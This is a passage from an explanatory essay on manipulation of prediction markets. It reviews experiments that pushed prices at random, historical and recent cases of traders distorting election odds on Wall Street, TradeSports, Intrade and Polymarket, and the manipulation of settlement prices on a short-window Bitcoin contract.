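Many real manipulators would be satisfied if decision-makers did nothing. A company that opposes a safety rule only needs officials to doubt a market price that implies its product is unsafe; it doesn't have to convince them that the product is safe. The uninformed speculator in Goldstein and Guembel's model also gains when a manager cancels a project, but he has to trade to cause the cancellation, and the manager is right to take the sales seriously. Creating distrust may not require any trading, since the mere chance of manipulation discouraged managers in the clean rounds.

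A rumour of manipulation might therefore achieve some of a manipulator's aims for free, though none of these experiments tested one. The experimenters truthfully told the managers that the chance of manipulation was 50%. Officials might give less weight to an anonymous claim, or to one from a company with an obvious interest in discrediting the market.

Knowledge Problem's blog post *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend* defends these markets but concedes that possible manipulation puts "an implied asterisk" beside every price. People may also be more suspicious of markets than of the alternatives. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu in which some participants had an incentive to manipulate. Markets pooled information better than group discussions did, but people reported more trust in the groups.

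Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who may trade and telling decision-makers about the restriction to reassure them. They also propose testing whether managers trust prices more after seeing how similar markets have performed. Such a record would have helped in the rounds without manipulation, where the highest price was nearly always right. But it could mislead managers if a manipulator had left earlier markets alone to wait for a more important decision.

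## Field experiments that pushed prices at random

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how long a manipulator's effect on a price lasts. Suppose a rich trader pushes an election contract from 50 cents to 55, and two months later it sells for 58. The effect may have lasted, or other traders may have reversed it and then raised the price because the candidate did well in a debate.

Researchers can get round this by pushing prices themselves, in directions chosen at random. News is then as likely to raise the prices they pushed up as the ones they pushed down. Over enough pushes, the effect of news averages out, and any remaining gap between the two groups is the effect of the pushes. This can take many pushes. In the largest such experiment, by Rasooly and Rozzi, the margins of error imply that a typical price moved about five points in a week for unrelated reasons, and about 13 points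 in 60 days. A five-point push can't be detected amid those movements in one market, but it shows up clearly in the average of several hundred.

How long a push affected prices varied between experiments. The effect disappeared within minutes at racetracks and within about a day on the Iowa election market, but on Manifold more than half of it remained after two months.

### Bets withdrawn before the race

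In pari-mutuel racetrack betting, all the money goes into a common pool, and the people who backed the winner share it after the track takes its cut. A horse's odds depend on its share of the pool, so they keep changing until the race starts. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 and then cancelled them. For each horse he bet on, he left another with similar odds alone as a control. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled about 12 minutes after betting, and the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

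Much of that disappearance was mechanical. Suppose a pool holds $20,000, including $2,000 on each of two similar horses. A $500 bet raises the first horse's share from 10% to 12.2%, and cancelling it brings the share back to 10% even if nobody else reacts. The experiment tested whether the false odds led other people to bet differently while they were displayed. If people had taken the bet as a sign of inside information and followed it, the first horse would have ended up with more money on it than the second.

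Other bettors followed the bets slightly, but the net effect was close to zero and could easily have been chance. In an earlier draft, *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?* (1996), Camerer concluded that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. The published version suggests that some of them had, and that the others' reactions roughly cancelled this out. The later explanation is less comforting, because the two groups might not balance in another market.

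Racetrack bettors also have a good reason to ignore a large early bet. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, point out that a winning bet pays less when more people back the same horse, so an insider should wait until the last moment to keep others from copying the bet. Camerer bet well before the race, before most of the money was bet. In a prediction market, a buyer locks in her price when she trades, so an insider doesn't have this reason to wait, and an early purchase is a more believable sign of inside information.

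### Eleven evenings on the Iowa market

Rhode and Strumpf studied older attempts to move election odds and also ran their own experiment during the 2000 presidential election. The Iowa Electronic Markets had two linked markets on the race. One paid $1 on the candidate with the most popular votes, and the other paid according to the candidates' shares of the vote. About a thousand people were active in them.

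Starting 110 days before the election, one of the two researchers made eleven planned sets of trades, roughly one every ten days. They used the last digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which party to favour. Four sets were only in the winner market, three were only in the vote-share market and four were in both, for a total of 15 bets. A standard bet was $240 in the winner market or $120 in the vote-share market, where only $66 changed hands on an average day. The bets came to $3,116, about 2% of all trading. The researchers chose late evenings, which favoured the manipulation because few people were watching and it was hard to check for news.

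Comparing prices in the linked markets could show how other traders interpreted a push in one of them. If nobody was watching, the pushed price would stay at its new level and the other price wouldn't move. If traders took the push for news, both prices should move, since both depended on the same vote. If traders were watching and weren't fooled, the pushed price should jump and then fall back, while the other stayed still.

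| Pushes | Rise in the first half hour, as a share of the price | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 4% | Half gone in 2 hours, all gone within 12 |
| Winner market only | 7% | Almost all gone within 5 hours |
| Vote-share market only | Under 1% | Unchanged for 9 hours, then quickly gone |
| Earlier half of the campaign | Small | Gone in 2½ hours |
| Later half of the campaign | 8% | Gone after about 24 hours |

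When the researcher pushed both markets at once, prices stayed about 2% too high for twelve hours and took about a day to recover. Rhode and Strumpf expected this, because someone with real inside information would trade in both markets. They were more surprised that pushes lasted longer in the later, larger market, and suggest that the people who joined late had less experience. There were so few pushes of each kind that these differences could also be due to chance.

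When the researcher pushed only one market, the price in the other barely moved, and Rhode and Strumpf conclude that the pushes did not change anyone's beliefs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a change in beliefs would have been hard to see. By their own estimate of how the two prices were related, a rise from 50 to 52.5 cents in the winner market 50 days before the election should have gone with a rise of less than half a cent in the vote-share market, and the vote-share price ordinarily moved that much in a day.

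The return to the old price is also less certain than it looks in the table. The winner contract moved by 3.8 cents on an average day, which is more than the average push of 2.5 cents. With eight pushes in that market, the estimate of how much of the effect remained after a day could be off by a cent and a half in either direction. The experiment is good evidence that most of the effect disappeared quickly, but it could not have detected a small part of it that lasted for weeks.

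### Pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi designed their experiment to detect a small remaining effect on prices. They used Manifold because it had thousands of markets, on subjects from artificial intelligence and the war in Ukraine to Taylor Swift. Traders used a currency called mana, which they could not convert back into dollars but could donate to a charity of their choice at 100 mana to the dollar. The platform also ranked traders by their earnings.

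Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi assigned each market to one of three groups with equal probability. In the first group they bought "yes" contracts until the price rose by five points, in the second they bought "no" contracts until it fell by five points, and in the third they did nothing. They pushed each market only once and then recorded its price every hour for 30 days. The effect was still so clear after 30 days that they added an unplanned reading at 60 days.

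Immediately after the pushes, the "yes" and "no" groups were ten points further apart than they would otherwise have been. The table shows how much of that gap remained.

| Time since the push | Gap | 95% confidence interval | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days, all markets | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |
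| 60 days, undecided markets only | 5.9 points | 3.6 to 8.1 | 41% |

The last row leaves out 46 markets whose questions had already been answered, because an early push could no longer affect their prices. Rasooly and Rozzi guessed, in the plan they filed before the experiment, that only about three of the ten points would remain after the first week. Most of the correction that did happen came early, as in their simulations, and traders undid only another 6% of the gap over the next three weeks. The further drop by day 60 is well within the margin of error.

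Pushes in both directions still affected prices after a week. The "yes" group was about 4.4 points above the untouched markets and the "no" group about 3.1 points below them, though the difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. To check whether bets in one market had affected others on similar subjects, Rasooly and Rozzi dropped 74 markets that looked related. The one-week gap between the "yes" and "no" groups stayed at 7.5 points.

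No push cost more than $2, because the researchers skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 mana to move by five points. If the right price was 0.50, they could expect to lose about ten cents on a $2 push, and a trader who reversed it could expect to win only about the same amount for charity.

### Which markets corrected the price

The average combines very different results from busy and quiet markets. Rasooly and Rozzi split their sample by five characteristics they recorded before each push.

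| Characteristic of the market | Share undone in a week if yes | Share undone in a week if no | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Above-median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Above-median number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Above-median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

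The first row explains much of the headline result. Most of the markets had no trades in the day before the push, and in such a market a false price can last a week because nobody trades against it, even if it fools no one. Where people had been trading, they reversed about half of the push within a week. That is still far slower than in Iowa, so a lack of trading doesn't fully explain the result.

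The Metaculus row is relevant to the other possible reason, that traders believed the new price. Traders who can look up an outside forecast have less need to learn from the market price, and should notice sooner when it has moved for no reason. The share undone was twice as high in markets with a matching Metaculus question, but only about 76 of the 817 markets had one, and the difference could plausibly be chance.

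Rasooly and Rozzi caution that they did not assign any of these characteristics at random. Questions that appear on Metaculus are probably more popular too, so the rows may partly measure the same thing. But the pattern continues among the most active markets. People undid 37% of the push within a week in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), and 46% in the quarter with the highest volume. A clear gap remained even in these larger markets.

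### The same test with dollars

Manifold's traders cared what mana was worth, which weakens the objection that people are careless with play money. In April 2024 the company announced that it would cut the donation rate by a factor of ten and gave users a short time to donate at the old rate. In the next week, the value of donations to the charity fund most popular with users rose more than 200-fold. Many of the accounts also belonged to automated programs, which looked for mispriced contracts even when the stakes were small.

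Rasooly and Rozzi got a more direct test when Manifold opened some markets in a second currency, which users could redeem at about a dollar per unit, less a 5% fee. The rules and interface were otherwise nearly the same. From December 2024 to February 2025, they moved prices in 110 of these markets up or down by four points. They had no control group this time because there were too few markets. They chose four points instead of five because an early version of their paper was already circulating, and traders who saw repeated five-point jumps might have recognized the experiment.

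The gap started at eight points and fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, by which time traders had undone about 42% of it. In the 89 markets with a reading on the seventh day, the gap was 3.5 points. Manifold closed the scheme on the day the researchers had planned to finish.

Traders seem to have corrected the dollar markets faster than the mana markets, where they undid only 25% of the price change in a week. But the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the gap left after six days runs from about 1.8 to 7.5 points, or from a nearly complete recovery to hardly any. The dollar markets were also busier. When Rasooly and Rozzi compared only markets with recent trading, the share undone was 43% with dollars and 51% with mana. Real money by itself doesn't appear to have made much difference, though the average push cost only $15.72 and the largest $175.

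### Why Iowa recovered and Manifold did not

The size of the push can't explain this difference. Pushes in Iowa's winner market were half as large on average as Manifold's, yet they faded much faster. If small pushes last because they look believable, Iowa's should have lasted at least as long.

Differences in attention are a more plausible explanation. Iowa had about a thousand traders following a presidential election, while the average Manifold market had 27 traders in total. At Camerer's racetracks, a crowd was watching the odds before each race.

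How long traders must wait to be paid also matters. Reversing a five-point error has an expected profit of five cents on the dollar, which is excellent over an afternoon at the racetrack, good over the few weeks or months before an election, and poor over two years. Some of the Manifold markets had almost two years left to run, and Rasooly and Rozzi included none with less than 30 days left.

Traders also need some idea of the right price. Racing is repetitive, and Rasooly and Rozzi think regular bettors broadly agree on what odds a given horse should have. Iowa's traders had polls and a second market on the same vote. Many questions on Manifold had no other published forecast, so a trader who saw the price rise from 40% to 45% had little to compare it with.

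The choice of markets also affects the Manifold result, in more than one direction. Leaving out markets with fewer than ten traders removed the easiest targets, so the average market on the site was probably even slower to recover than the figures indicate. Leaving out markets that were about to close removed some of those where correcting the price pays soonest. The $2 ceiling removed the markets with the most money behind the price, which could have affected the result either way. Under Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push might last longer in such markets, but in their sample, markets with more traders and more volume recovered further. Neither the $2 pushes nor the $175 one can establish what would happen on an exchange where moving the price costs millions.

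The experiments may disagree less than they seem to. Rhode and Strumpf could see a large effect disappear but could have missed a small one that lasted. If a fifth of the average push in Iowa's winner market had lasted until election day, the remaining effect would have been half a cent, too small to detect with eleven pushes. The experiments do disagree about how quickly the effects fade. Rhode and Strumpf could measure no remaining effect after 24 hours, while on Manifold half the effect remained after a week of trading in the more active markets.

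### Holding a price against resistance

None of these experimenters kept trading to defend a price, whereas a real manipulator would buy again on seeing the price slip. Camerer withdrew his money after a few minutes. Rhode and Strumpf waited about ten days between most of their pushes and chose the side at random, so they sometimes reversed their own earlier pushes. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed each market only once.

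Manipulation costs more when other traders respond faster. Suppose a manipulator wants to keep a price at 0.55 for eight weeks when the right price is 0.50, in a market that uses the logarithmic rule with b = 1,000. If other traders undo a quarter of the push each week, as on Manifold, and she restores it each time, her expected loss is about $20. If they undo all of it every twelve hours, as the Iowa averages suggest, she has to repeat the full push 111 times, and her expected loss is about $560.

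Both figures are based on the assumption that traders keep responding at the same speed, which no experiment has tested. Rasooly and Rozzi think repeated purchases of varying size would work better than their single pushes, and that their results therefore understate the danger. Traders who face the same buyer every night might accept her price, or run out of money to bet against her. But they might also recognise her and start waiting for her orders, as Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts, and other traders could join them after hearing about the easy profits.

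The experiments also did not test whether a false price does any harm. The researchers were not trying to influence the outcomes, and they did not check whether anyone had read, believed or acted on the prices. A market that nobody had traded in for a day probably also had few readers, so the pushes that lasted longest may have misled the fewest people.

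## Attempts to move election odds, from Wall Street to Polymarket

Political operatives and rich partisans have motives that the experimenters lacked, and they can keep trading to defend a false price. Their attempts are harder to study because they don't time their trades at random and rarely explain them. Judging each case therefore requires evidence about the trader's intent as well as the price.

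### Party money on Wall Street

Between 1880 and 1944, New Yorkers bet openly on presidential, state and city elections in pool rooms, hotels and brokers' offices. The sums were far larger than Iowa's. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that people wagered $158 million in 1916, in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the election campaigns spent. There were no scientific polls until the mid-1930s, and newspapers printed the odds almost daily in the month before an election. Around 1900 they also printed bettors' names and stakes.

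Party politicians were among those who tried to move election odds. Richard Croker, a leader of Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine in New York City, made well-publicised bets on William Jennings Bryan in 1900, against his own preferences. Tammany and Republicans on Wall Street reputedly kept their own funds for betting. In 1916, Democrats complained that money was flowing to Wall Street to lengthen the odds against Woodrow Wilson and so influence upstate farmers, who followed the betting.

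Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for such complaints and found 46. In 19, somebody accused bettors of deliberately driving the odds away from their proper level. The other 27 concerned cheaper tricks. In a wash bet, two confederates bet with each other at false odds for publicity. In a bluff, someone offers a bet at false odds and withdraws it when anyone accepts.

They conclude that prices returned to near their earlier level within days of an alleged attack, but their estimates show a less clear pattern. The table shows how far, in cents on a $1 contract, the price moved from its average over the week before in the direction the manipulators supposedly wanted.

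| Alleged push | Same day | Next day | Five days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the Democrat, presidential races | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| For the Republican, presidential races | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| For the Democrat, all races | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| For the Republican, all races | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The large jumps for Democratic presidential candidates mostly disappeared. But when state and city races are included, the rise for Democrats lasted at least five days, and Rhode and Strumpf suggest that manipulation had longer effects in local races. Half of the alleged attacks came in the last four days of a campaign, so those distortions needed to last four days at most to be useful. This timing also means that the five-day figures are based on only some of the 19 cases.

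The evidence that anyone moved these prices deliberately is weak. The accusers often had a stake in the race, and a real swing in the campaign could have produced both the price change and the complaint. Rhode and Strumpf can't rule out that news moved the price in some cases, and if it did, there was no reason for the price to return to its earlier level.

Wash bets and bluffs cost almost nothing, so they would be more worrying if they worked. The Democrat's price did not rise after the 22 accusations of such tricks against Democrats. The accusations against Republicans in presidential races, of which there were at most five, coincided with a fall of about five cents in the Democrat's price that lasted at least five days. With so few cases, one or two bad weeks for a candidate could explain the fall, and Rhode and Strumpf dismiss the effect of these tricks as negligible.

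There is also little sign that party money biased the odds in general. The accusations mostly concerned attempts to inflate the favourite's price. If these had usually succeeded, buyers of favourites would have lost money, but they gained an average of almost ten cents per $1 contract before commission. Buyers of Democratic candidates for governor did lose an average of 21 cents per contract, which fits the accusations against Tammany. But there were only 22 such elections, and hopeful Democrats could have overpaid without any plan to influence voters. In races for mayor, where Tammany should have had the most influence, buyers of Democrats gained about four cents.

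### Two sudden falls on TradeSports

By 2004, traders were mostly anonymous. TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin, ran the most influential market on that year's presidential election, with more than $15 million in trades. Its main contract paid $10 if George W. Bush won. On the afternoon of 15 October, the price fell from $5.40 to $1 in about three minutes. A smaller fall had occurred a month earlier.

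| | 13 September | 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 13 points in 14 minutes | 44 points in about 3 minutes |
| Value of trades during the fall | $40,247 | $21,000 |
| Time before the effect was no longer statistically detectable | About 45 minutes after the selling stopped | About 3 minutes after the selling stopped |
| Result if the seller had bought everything back at once | A gain of at most $1,635 | A loss of at least $2,736 |

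The October fall was less impressive than it looked, because very few contracts can have sold anywhere near 10%. The 4,416 that changed hands sold for an average of about 48% of their face value. If one person sold them all without owning any and held on until the election, that person's expected loss was about $2,800, assuming the right price was 54%. Bush won, so the actual loss would have been about $23,000.

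TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused the October fall, and described "rogue traders" who seemed determined to drive the price down. The blogger Donald Luskin accused the sellers of trying to swing the election to John Kerry, and there were rumours about the financier George Soros. The trading records that Rhode and Strumpf obtained did not identify anyone.

The way the October seller traded is better evidence of intent than the rumours. Anyone trying to get a good price for 4,416 contracts would have sold them slowly. The seller might have been hedging another bet or testing how many orders were waiting, but Rhode and Strumpf point out that there were cheaper ways to do both, and the exchange displayed the best fifteen orders on each side for free. The seller probably wanted to move the price, but we can only guess whether the reason was political.

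Rhode and Strumpf also caution against calling the attack a failure, because it got coverage in The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. That comparison overstates the coverage's value to the seller. The press reports they cite drew on TradeSports' statement that one investor had caused the fall, so readers learned about a suspicious trade at least as much as about any collapse in Bush's chances.

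Two other alleged attacks that autumn coincided with presidential debates. Rhode and Strumpf left these out of their analysis because the debates were themselves news.

### An appeal to party members in Berlin

The clearest evidence of intent is an email from the 1999 Berlin state election. It encouraged members of the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, to buy the party's contracts in an election market and so raise its forecast share of the vote. One recipient passed the email on to the people running the market.

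A small party had good reason to want a higher forecast. German parties generally need 5% of the vote to win seats, so supporters may desert a party they expect to fall short.

Deck and colleagues, who later reviewed the field before running their own experiment, write that the manipulation worked but that its effects were short-lived. Choo and colleagues cite Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel's study of the case as one of the few pieces of direct field evidence, because the party made its appeal openly. The evidence of the email's effect is less direct, because trading in every party's contracts increased after it went out, as one would expect shortly before an election.

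Party members shared the cost of this attempt, and no large trader was involved. Each member needed to buy only a little, so a position limit would not have stopped them. A party with thousands of loyal members might be able to move a small market without anyone placing a suspicious order.

### A wall of orders on Intrade

Intrade, the successor to TradeSports, took more than $230 million in wagers on the 2012 presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, analysed every trade by the 6,300 accounts, which were identified only by number. One account bet only on Mitt Romney or against Barack Obama, and lost $6.9 million when Obama won. It supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks.

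On the afternoon of the election, somebody was offering to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% of their $10 face value, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% or 71%. These orders tied up about $200,000. Nobody could push Obama's price above 71% without first buying everything on offer at that level. Most of the orders were eventually filled, and those trades showed the orders came from the same account.

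Betfair, the world's largest prediction market, offered almost identical contracts. As results came in that evening, Obama's price fluctuated but mostly rose on Betfair, while on Intrade it stayed near 70% despite heavy trading. Between 7:30 and 9:00 p.m. the trader spent more than $375,000 to hold Intrade's price at that level. When he stopped, it quickly rose to match Betfair's. About an hour later he resumed bidding for Romney at a lower price, and a gap between the exchanges opened again.

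This is strong evidence that one trader was distorting the price. Traders on both exchanges had the same news, so news can't explain the gap, which closed when he stopped trading and reopened when he returned. It is less clear that he caused the smaller gap over the last few months of the campaign, when Obama's price was usually five to ten points higher on Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi conclude that he may have sustained a modest distortion for several days and a larger one for a few hours.

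Other traders had an incentive to correct the price. Someone who put Obama's chances at 80% could buy at 70 and expect to make 14 cents on the dollar by the end of the night. But clearing the offers still standing at 7:30 would have taken more than $100,000, and traders couldn't send new money to Intrade at short notice. Buying Obama on Intrade while betting against him on Betfair required full deposits on both exchanges, in two currencies. As in the limited-capital models, many people could have known the price was wrong without having enough money on Intrade to change it.

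The $6.9 million overstates what the trader should have expected to lose, because Romney might have won. If the trader paid 30 cents for contracts worth 20 to 25 cents, his expected loss was between a sixth and a third of his stake, or roughly $1.1 million to $2.3 million. The 2012 presidential race cost more than $2.6 billion, so a wealthy supporter might have thought this a reasonable price.

Rothschild and Sethi consider several other reasons for the trades. If the trader was exploiting the price difference between the exchanges, he should have been selling Romney on Intrade, since Romney was cheaper on Betfair. If he simply thought Romney would win, he should also have bought on Betfair, although Americans found it difficult to use. He might have been hedging against a rise in share prices, because in 2004 the stock market had risen and fallen with Bush's chances. But when Obama did badly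 in the first debate of 2012 and his Intrade price fell from 71% to about 65%, share-index futures fell slightly, if they moved at all. A bet on Romney would therefore have been a poor hedge against the market as a whole, though it might have suited a narrower set of investments.

That leaves politics as the most plausible motive, but doesn't prove it. In the November 2015 version of the paper, Rothschild and Sethi call the evidence "suggestive". Another version, Rothschild and Sethi (2015), describes "a sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation by a well-funded trader". The timing partly supports the political explanation. The trader withdrew just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, when encouraging Romney's supporters to vote could achieve little more. But this doesn't explain why he came back an hour later.

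The price he defended still made Romney a clear underdog, which is odd if he hoped to influence voters. Perhaps he wanted to keep Romney from appearing to lose ground. Rothschild and Sethi cite a survey experiment with more than 23,000 Dutch voters in which a party's standing in the polls had no significant effect on people's voting intentions, but news that it was gaining ground did. They doubt that the trader achieved any wider aim. People noticed the strange orders that afternoon and posted pictures of them online, and anyone could compare Intrade's prices with Betfair's.

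### A $45 million bet that won

In 2024 a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, more than six times the size of the Romney trader's position. Smart and colleagues mention the bet as an example of a large trader temporarily pushing up a candidate's odds. Like the Romney trader's bets, it moved the price, but this time the candidate won.

The size of the bet is not evidence of manipulation, because a confident rich person who only wants to make money will also bet a lot. A Kelly bettor who gives a candidate a 70% chance when the price is 60% stakes a quarter of her wealth. With $180 million, she would bet $45 million even if she didn't care where the price ended up. On a smaller scale, one Intrade account risked $2.1 million, almost all of it backing Obama, and made a profit of $867,000. Betting in only one direction is not suspicious either, since 87% of Intrade's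 traders never changed sides.

The French trader's winning bets don't rule out manipulation either. Suppose a large buyer is equally likely to be well informed, in which case his candidate wins 70% of the time, or a manipulator, in which case his candidate wins 50% of the time. If his candidate wins, the probability that he was informed rises only from 50% to 58%.

How a trader buys reveals more about his intention than how much he spends. Someone who wants only profit tries to pay as little as possible, so he spreads out his orders, avoids attention and uses the cheapest exchange. Someone who wants people to see a high price has reason to buy quickly, or while others are watching, and to keep paying more than he needs to. The October seller on TradeSports accepted terrible prices to sell within minutes, and the Romney trader defended a price on the more expensive exchange. The $45 million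 total doesn't show how the French trader bought, so we can't infer his intention from it.

The test that worked for Intrade would be less conclusive here, because an informed buyer who can use only one exchange also opens a gap between its price and those on other exchanges, and in that case the other prices may be wrong. The decisive evidence on Intrade was that its price moved to Betfair's level when the trader stepped aside, rather than Betfair's price moving to Intrade's.

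For someone who only wants a good forecast, the trader's motive may matter less than it seems. In the Kelly model, an honest bettor who wrongly believes Trump has a 90% chance distorts the price as much as a manipulator who bets the same amount. Trump's victory also doesn't show which price was right. If his true chance was 50%, a price of 60% was ten points too high, but he could still have won.

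### From $500 limits to $100 million trades

Such a bet was impossible on some older exchanges, which limited how much each person could stake. The Iowa market's limit was $500, so taking $45 million would have required 90,000 accounts. PredictIt's limit was $3,500 in 2025. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets like these, where no single participant could have much influence. Some newer exchanges accept positions in the millions. A few weeks before the 2024 vote, Kalshi won the right to offer election contracts, and within days it announced that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

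Higher limits also allow larger corrections. If the French trader paid an average of 60 cents per $1 contract, the people betting against him had to put up $30 million. That would take almost 8,600 people with a limit of $3,500, but only six with a limit of $5 million. Removing the limit therefore helps if some of the few people who can afford such bets know the right price and are willing to risk their money on it, but does harm if the richest bettor is also the most biased.

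Large stakes predate Polymarket. In the 1930s, New York newspapers reported six-figure bets by unnamed leaders of business and entertainment, and Intrade later accepted almost $7 million from one account. These markets are probably a better guide to Polymarket than Iowa's is, and their record is less reassuring.

The law has changed as well. When Rhode and Strumpf wrote in 2006, Iowa's market was the only legal one for political futures in the United States. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, later sued Intrade for serving Americans without registering as an exchange. Intrade then closed its American accounts in December 2012 and stopped all trading the following March.

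Federal law now requires exchanges to guard against insider trading, according to ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026). Kalshi and Polymarket say their rules are meant to stop candidates and campaign staff from trading on their own races. On 31 August 2026, Kalshi disclosed that it had fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina, and suspended her for three years because she had traded on her own race. Half of the states, however, have statutes that broadly ban betting on elections, and courts have been hearing a series of cases over whether states can apply their gambling laws to these exchanges.

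An exchange that bans candidates from trading doesn't have to work out why a candidate bet on herself. She may have seen a good private poll, or she may want to look like a winner. But the ban does nothing about a rich supporter with no role in the campaign, who could be in the same position as the Romney trader. The New York Curb Association, whose members traded shares on Broad Street, had a broader rule in 1912. It threatened to suspend members for betting on elections or for "reporting alleged bets to the press".

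### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first major American elections since prediction markets became mainstream. Polymarket and Kalshi offered contracts on thousands of outcomes, formed partnerships with news organisations and posted "projections" on social media (The Straits Times, *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation*, 2026). ABC News reported in September that trading could reach billions of dollars.

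Prediction markets made two embarrassing forecasting errors earlier in the year, but neither is evidence of manipulation. In Wisconsin, the markets heavily favoured a candidate who lost the primary for governor. The polls had been badly wrong too, so traders may have relied on the same poor information as everybody else. In the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June, the markets favoured the Republican Spencer Pratt to reach the run-off, but he did not. Candidates with a 75% chance should lose a quarter of the time, so a single upset is weak evidence even of a bad forecast.

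The Los Angeles odds still misled people. Right-wing influencers cited them as proof that election officials had cheated, and some of the posts were labeled as paid partnerships. Kalshi later told its paid partners not to question official results and said it would drop anyone who alleged a rigged election without evidence. This confusion didn't require a distorted price, but the episode suggests a use for one that the earlier cases didn't. Someone who planned to dispute a result could raise the losing candidate's odds beforehand and cite them afterwards.

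Kalshi responds to worries about manipulation with the usual argument that other traders profit by cancelling it out. It also says its prices match outcomes closely, with events priced at 60% happening almost 60% of the time.

The second claim doesn't support the first. Suppose that 1,000 contracts sell for 60 cents and that manipulators have pushed 20 of them up from a correct price of 40 cents. On average, 596 of the events will happen. The exchange can truthfully report that its 60% forecasts come true almost 60% of the time, even though 20 of them are 20 points too high. Those 20 could be the ones that campaigns and reporters care about most.

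Pushing prices deliberately is a better test of the first claim. Rasooly and Rozzi did this on Manifold, for $2 or less per market, and more than half of the effect remained after two months. Kalshi and Polymarket have far more traders than Manifold, and the claim may well be right for a heavily traded contract, such as one on control of the Senate. But they offer thousands of contracts, some of which probably have few orders waiting, and the billions traded elsewhere on the exchange don't make prices in those contracts any harder to move. Rhode and Strumpf found that attacks fade quickly, but the political markets they studied were all large, with many orders and only a few possible outcomes, so their finding may not apply to a little-traded market on a local race.

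Even a small, obscure market may be worth manipulating, because social media can spread its price to people who have no idea how little trading lies behind it. The price looks the same whether it took $20 or $20 million to move it. Readers could guard against this by checking how much money was waiting in buy and sell orders, if the post or news story gave that figure.

### Attempts that nobody noticed

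Choo and colleagues observe that people usually take the accuracy of prediction markets as a sign that manipulation fails, even though manipulators try to hide what they do. Most known cases came to light because the manipulators were careless or conspicuous. The price on TradeSports fell 44 points in three minutes, the trader on Intrade left huge orders in plain view, and one of the recipients in Berlin passed on the email. A trader who gradually raised a price by three points over a month might never attract attention.

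This can make manipulation look much less effective than it is. Suppose that, of 100 attempts, 50 are sudden and soon reversed and 50 are gradual and lasting. If observers notice 80% of the sudden attempts and 4% of the gradual ones, they will record 40 failures and two successes. That is a failure rate of about 95%, while the true rate is 50%.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because some of the Wall Street accusations were probably false. A real swing in a campaign would then be recorded as a manipulation with a lasting effect. The known cases can show that a distortion of a certain size has happened, but not how often attempts succeed.

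Better records would make manipulation easier to detect. A chart of Intrade's prices would have shown only an unusually calm evening, and linking the orders to one trader required account numbers. Researchers seldom see such data. Choo and colleagues mention another team that studied manipulation on Bitcoin exchanges using data from a breach.

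## Changing the settlement or the news instead of the price

The Romney trader on Intrade had to keep spending money to counter traders who thought his price was wrong. His task would have been easier if he could have decided which side got paid, since other traders correct a false price only because they expect the contract to pay out according to the truth.

Suppose a contract on a peace treaty sells for 9 cents, and a well-informed trader is certain that nobody will sign one. She can buy "no" for 91 cents and expect to make 9 cents. Then she learns of a 20% chance that the exchange will wrongly declare "yes". A "no" contract is now worth only 80 cents to her, so she should buy "yes" instead, and traders like her will push the price up to 20 cents. The price is then a good forecast of the payment, but it overstates the chance of a treaty.

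Accurate prices can help the attacker. Someone who can force a "yes" settlement makes 91 cents on each contract bought at 9 cents, but only 10 cents on each one bought at 90. The people who sold at 9 cents lose the most, even though they were right about the event.

### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. A large enough order can move Bitcoin's price for a few seconds, whereas trading can't change who won an election. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu argue that some traders moved Bitcoin's price to win their bets.

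The contract originally settled using a single price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Prices on Binance, the largest exchange, are typically within about 0.025% of Chainlink's, so heavy buying on Binance can be enough to push the settlement price above the contract's threshold.

Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its opening price just before the close, and "up" contracts sell for 10 cents. A trader buys 10,000 of them for $1,000, about a tenth of the usual volume in a window. She then buys $300,000 of Bitcoin and sells it after the close for 0.1% less, losing $300. If her Bitcoin purchase makes "up" win a third of the time, her contracts pay about $3,300 on average, and she expects to make about $2,000 overall.

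In the Bitcoin market she is an ordinary manipulator whose outside stake is her Polymarket bet. Other traders can profit by correcting Bitcoin's price, but they have only seconds to do it before the close, and a later correction doesn't change who won the bet.

The scheme is much older than Polymarket. Kumar and Seppi (1990) showed in a model that traders with no information can profit by taking a position in futures and then trading the underlying asset to move the price at which the futures settle. As more manipulators join, their profits fall to zero, but they still affect the market's liquidity.

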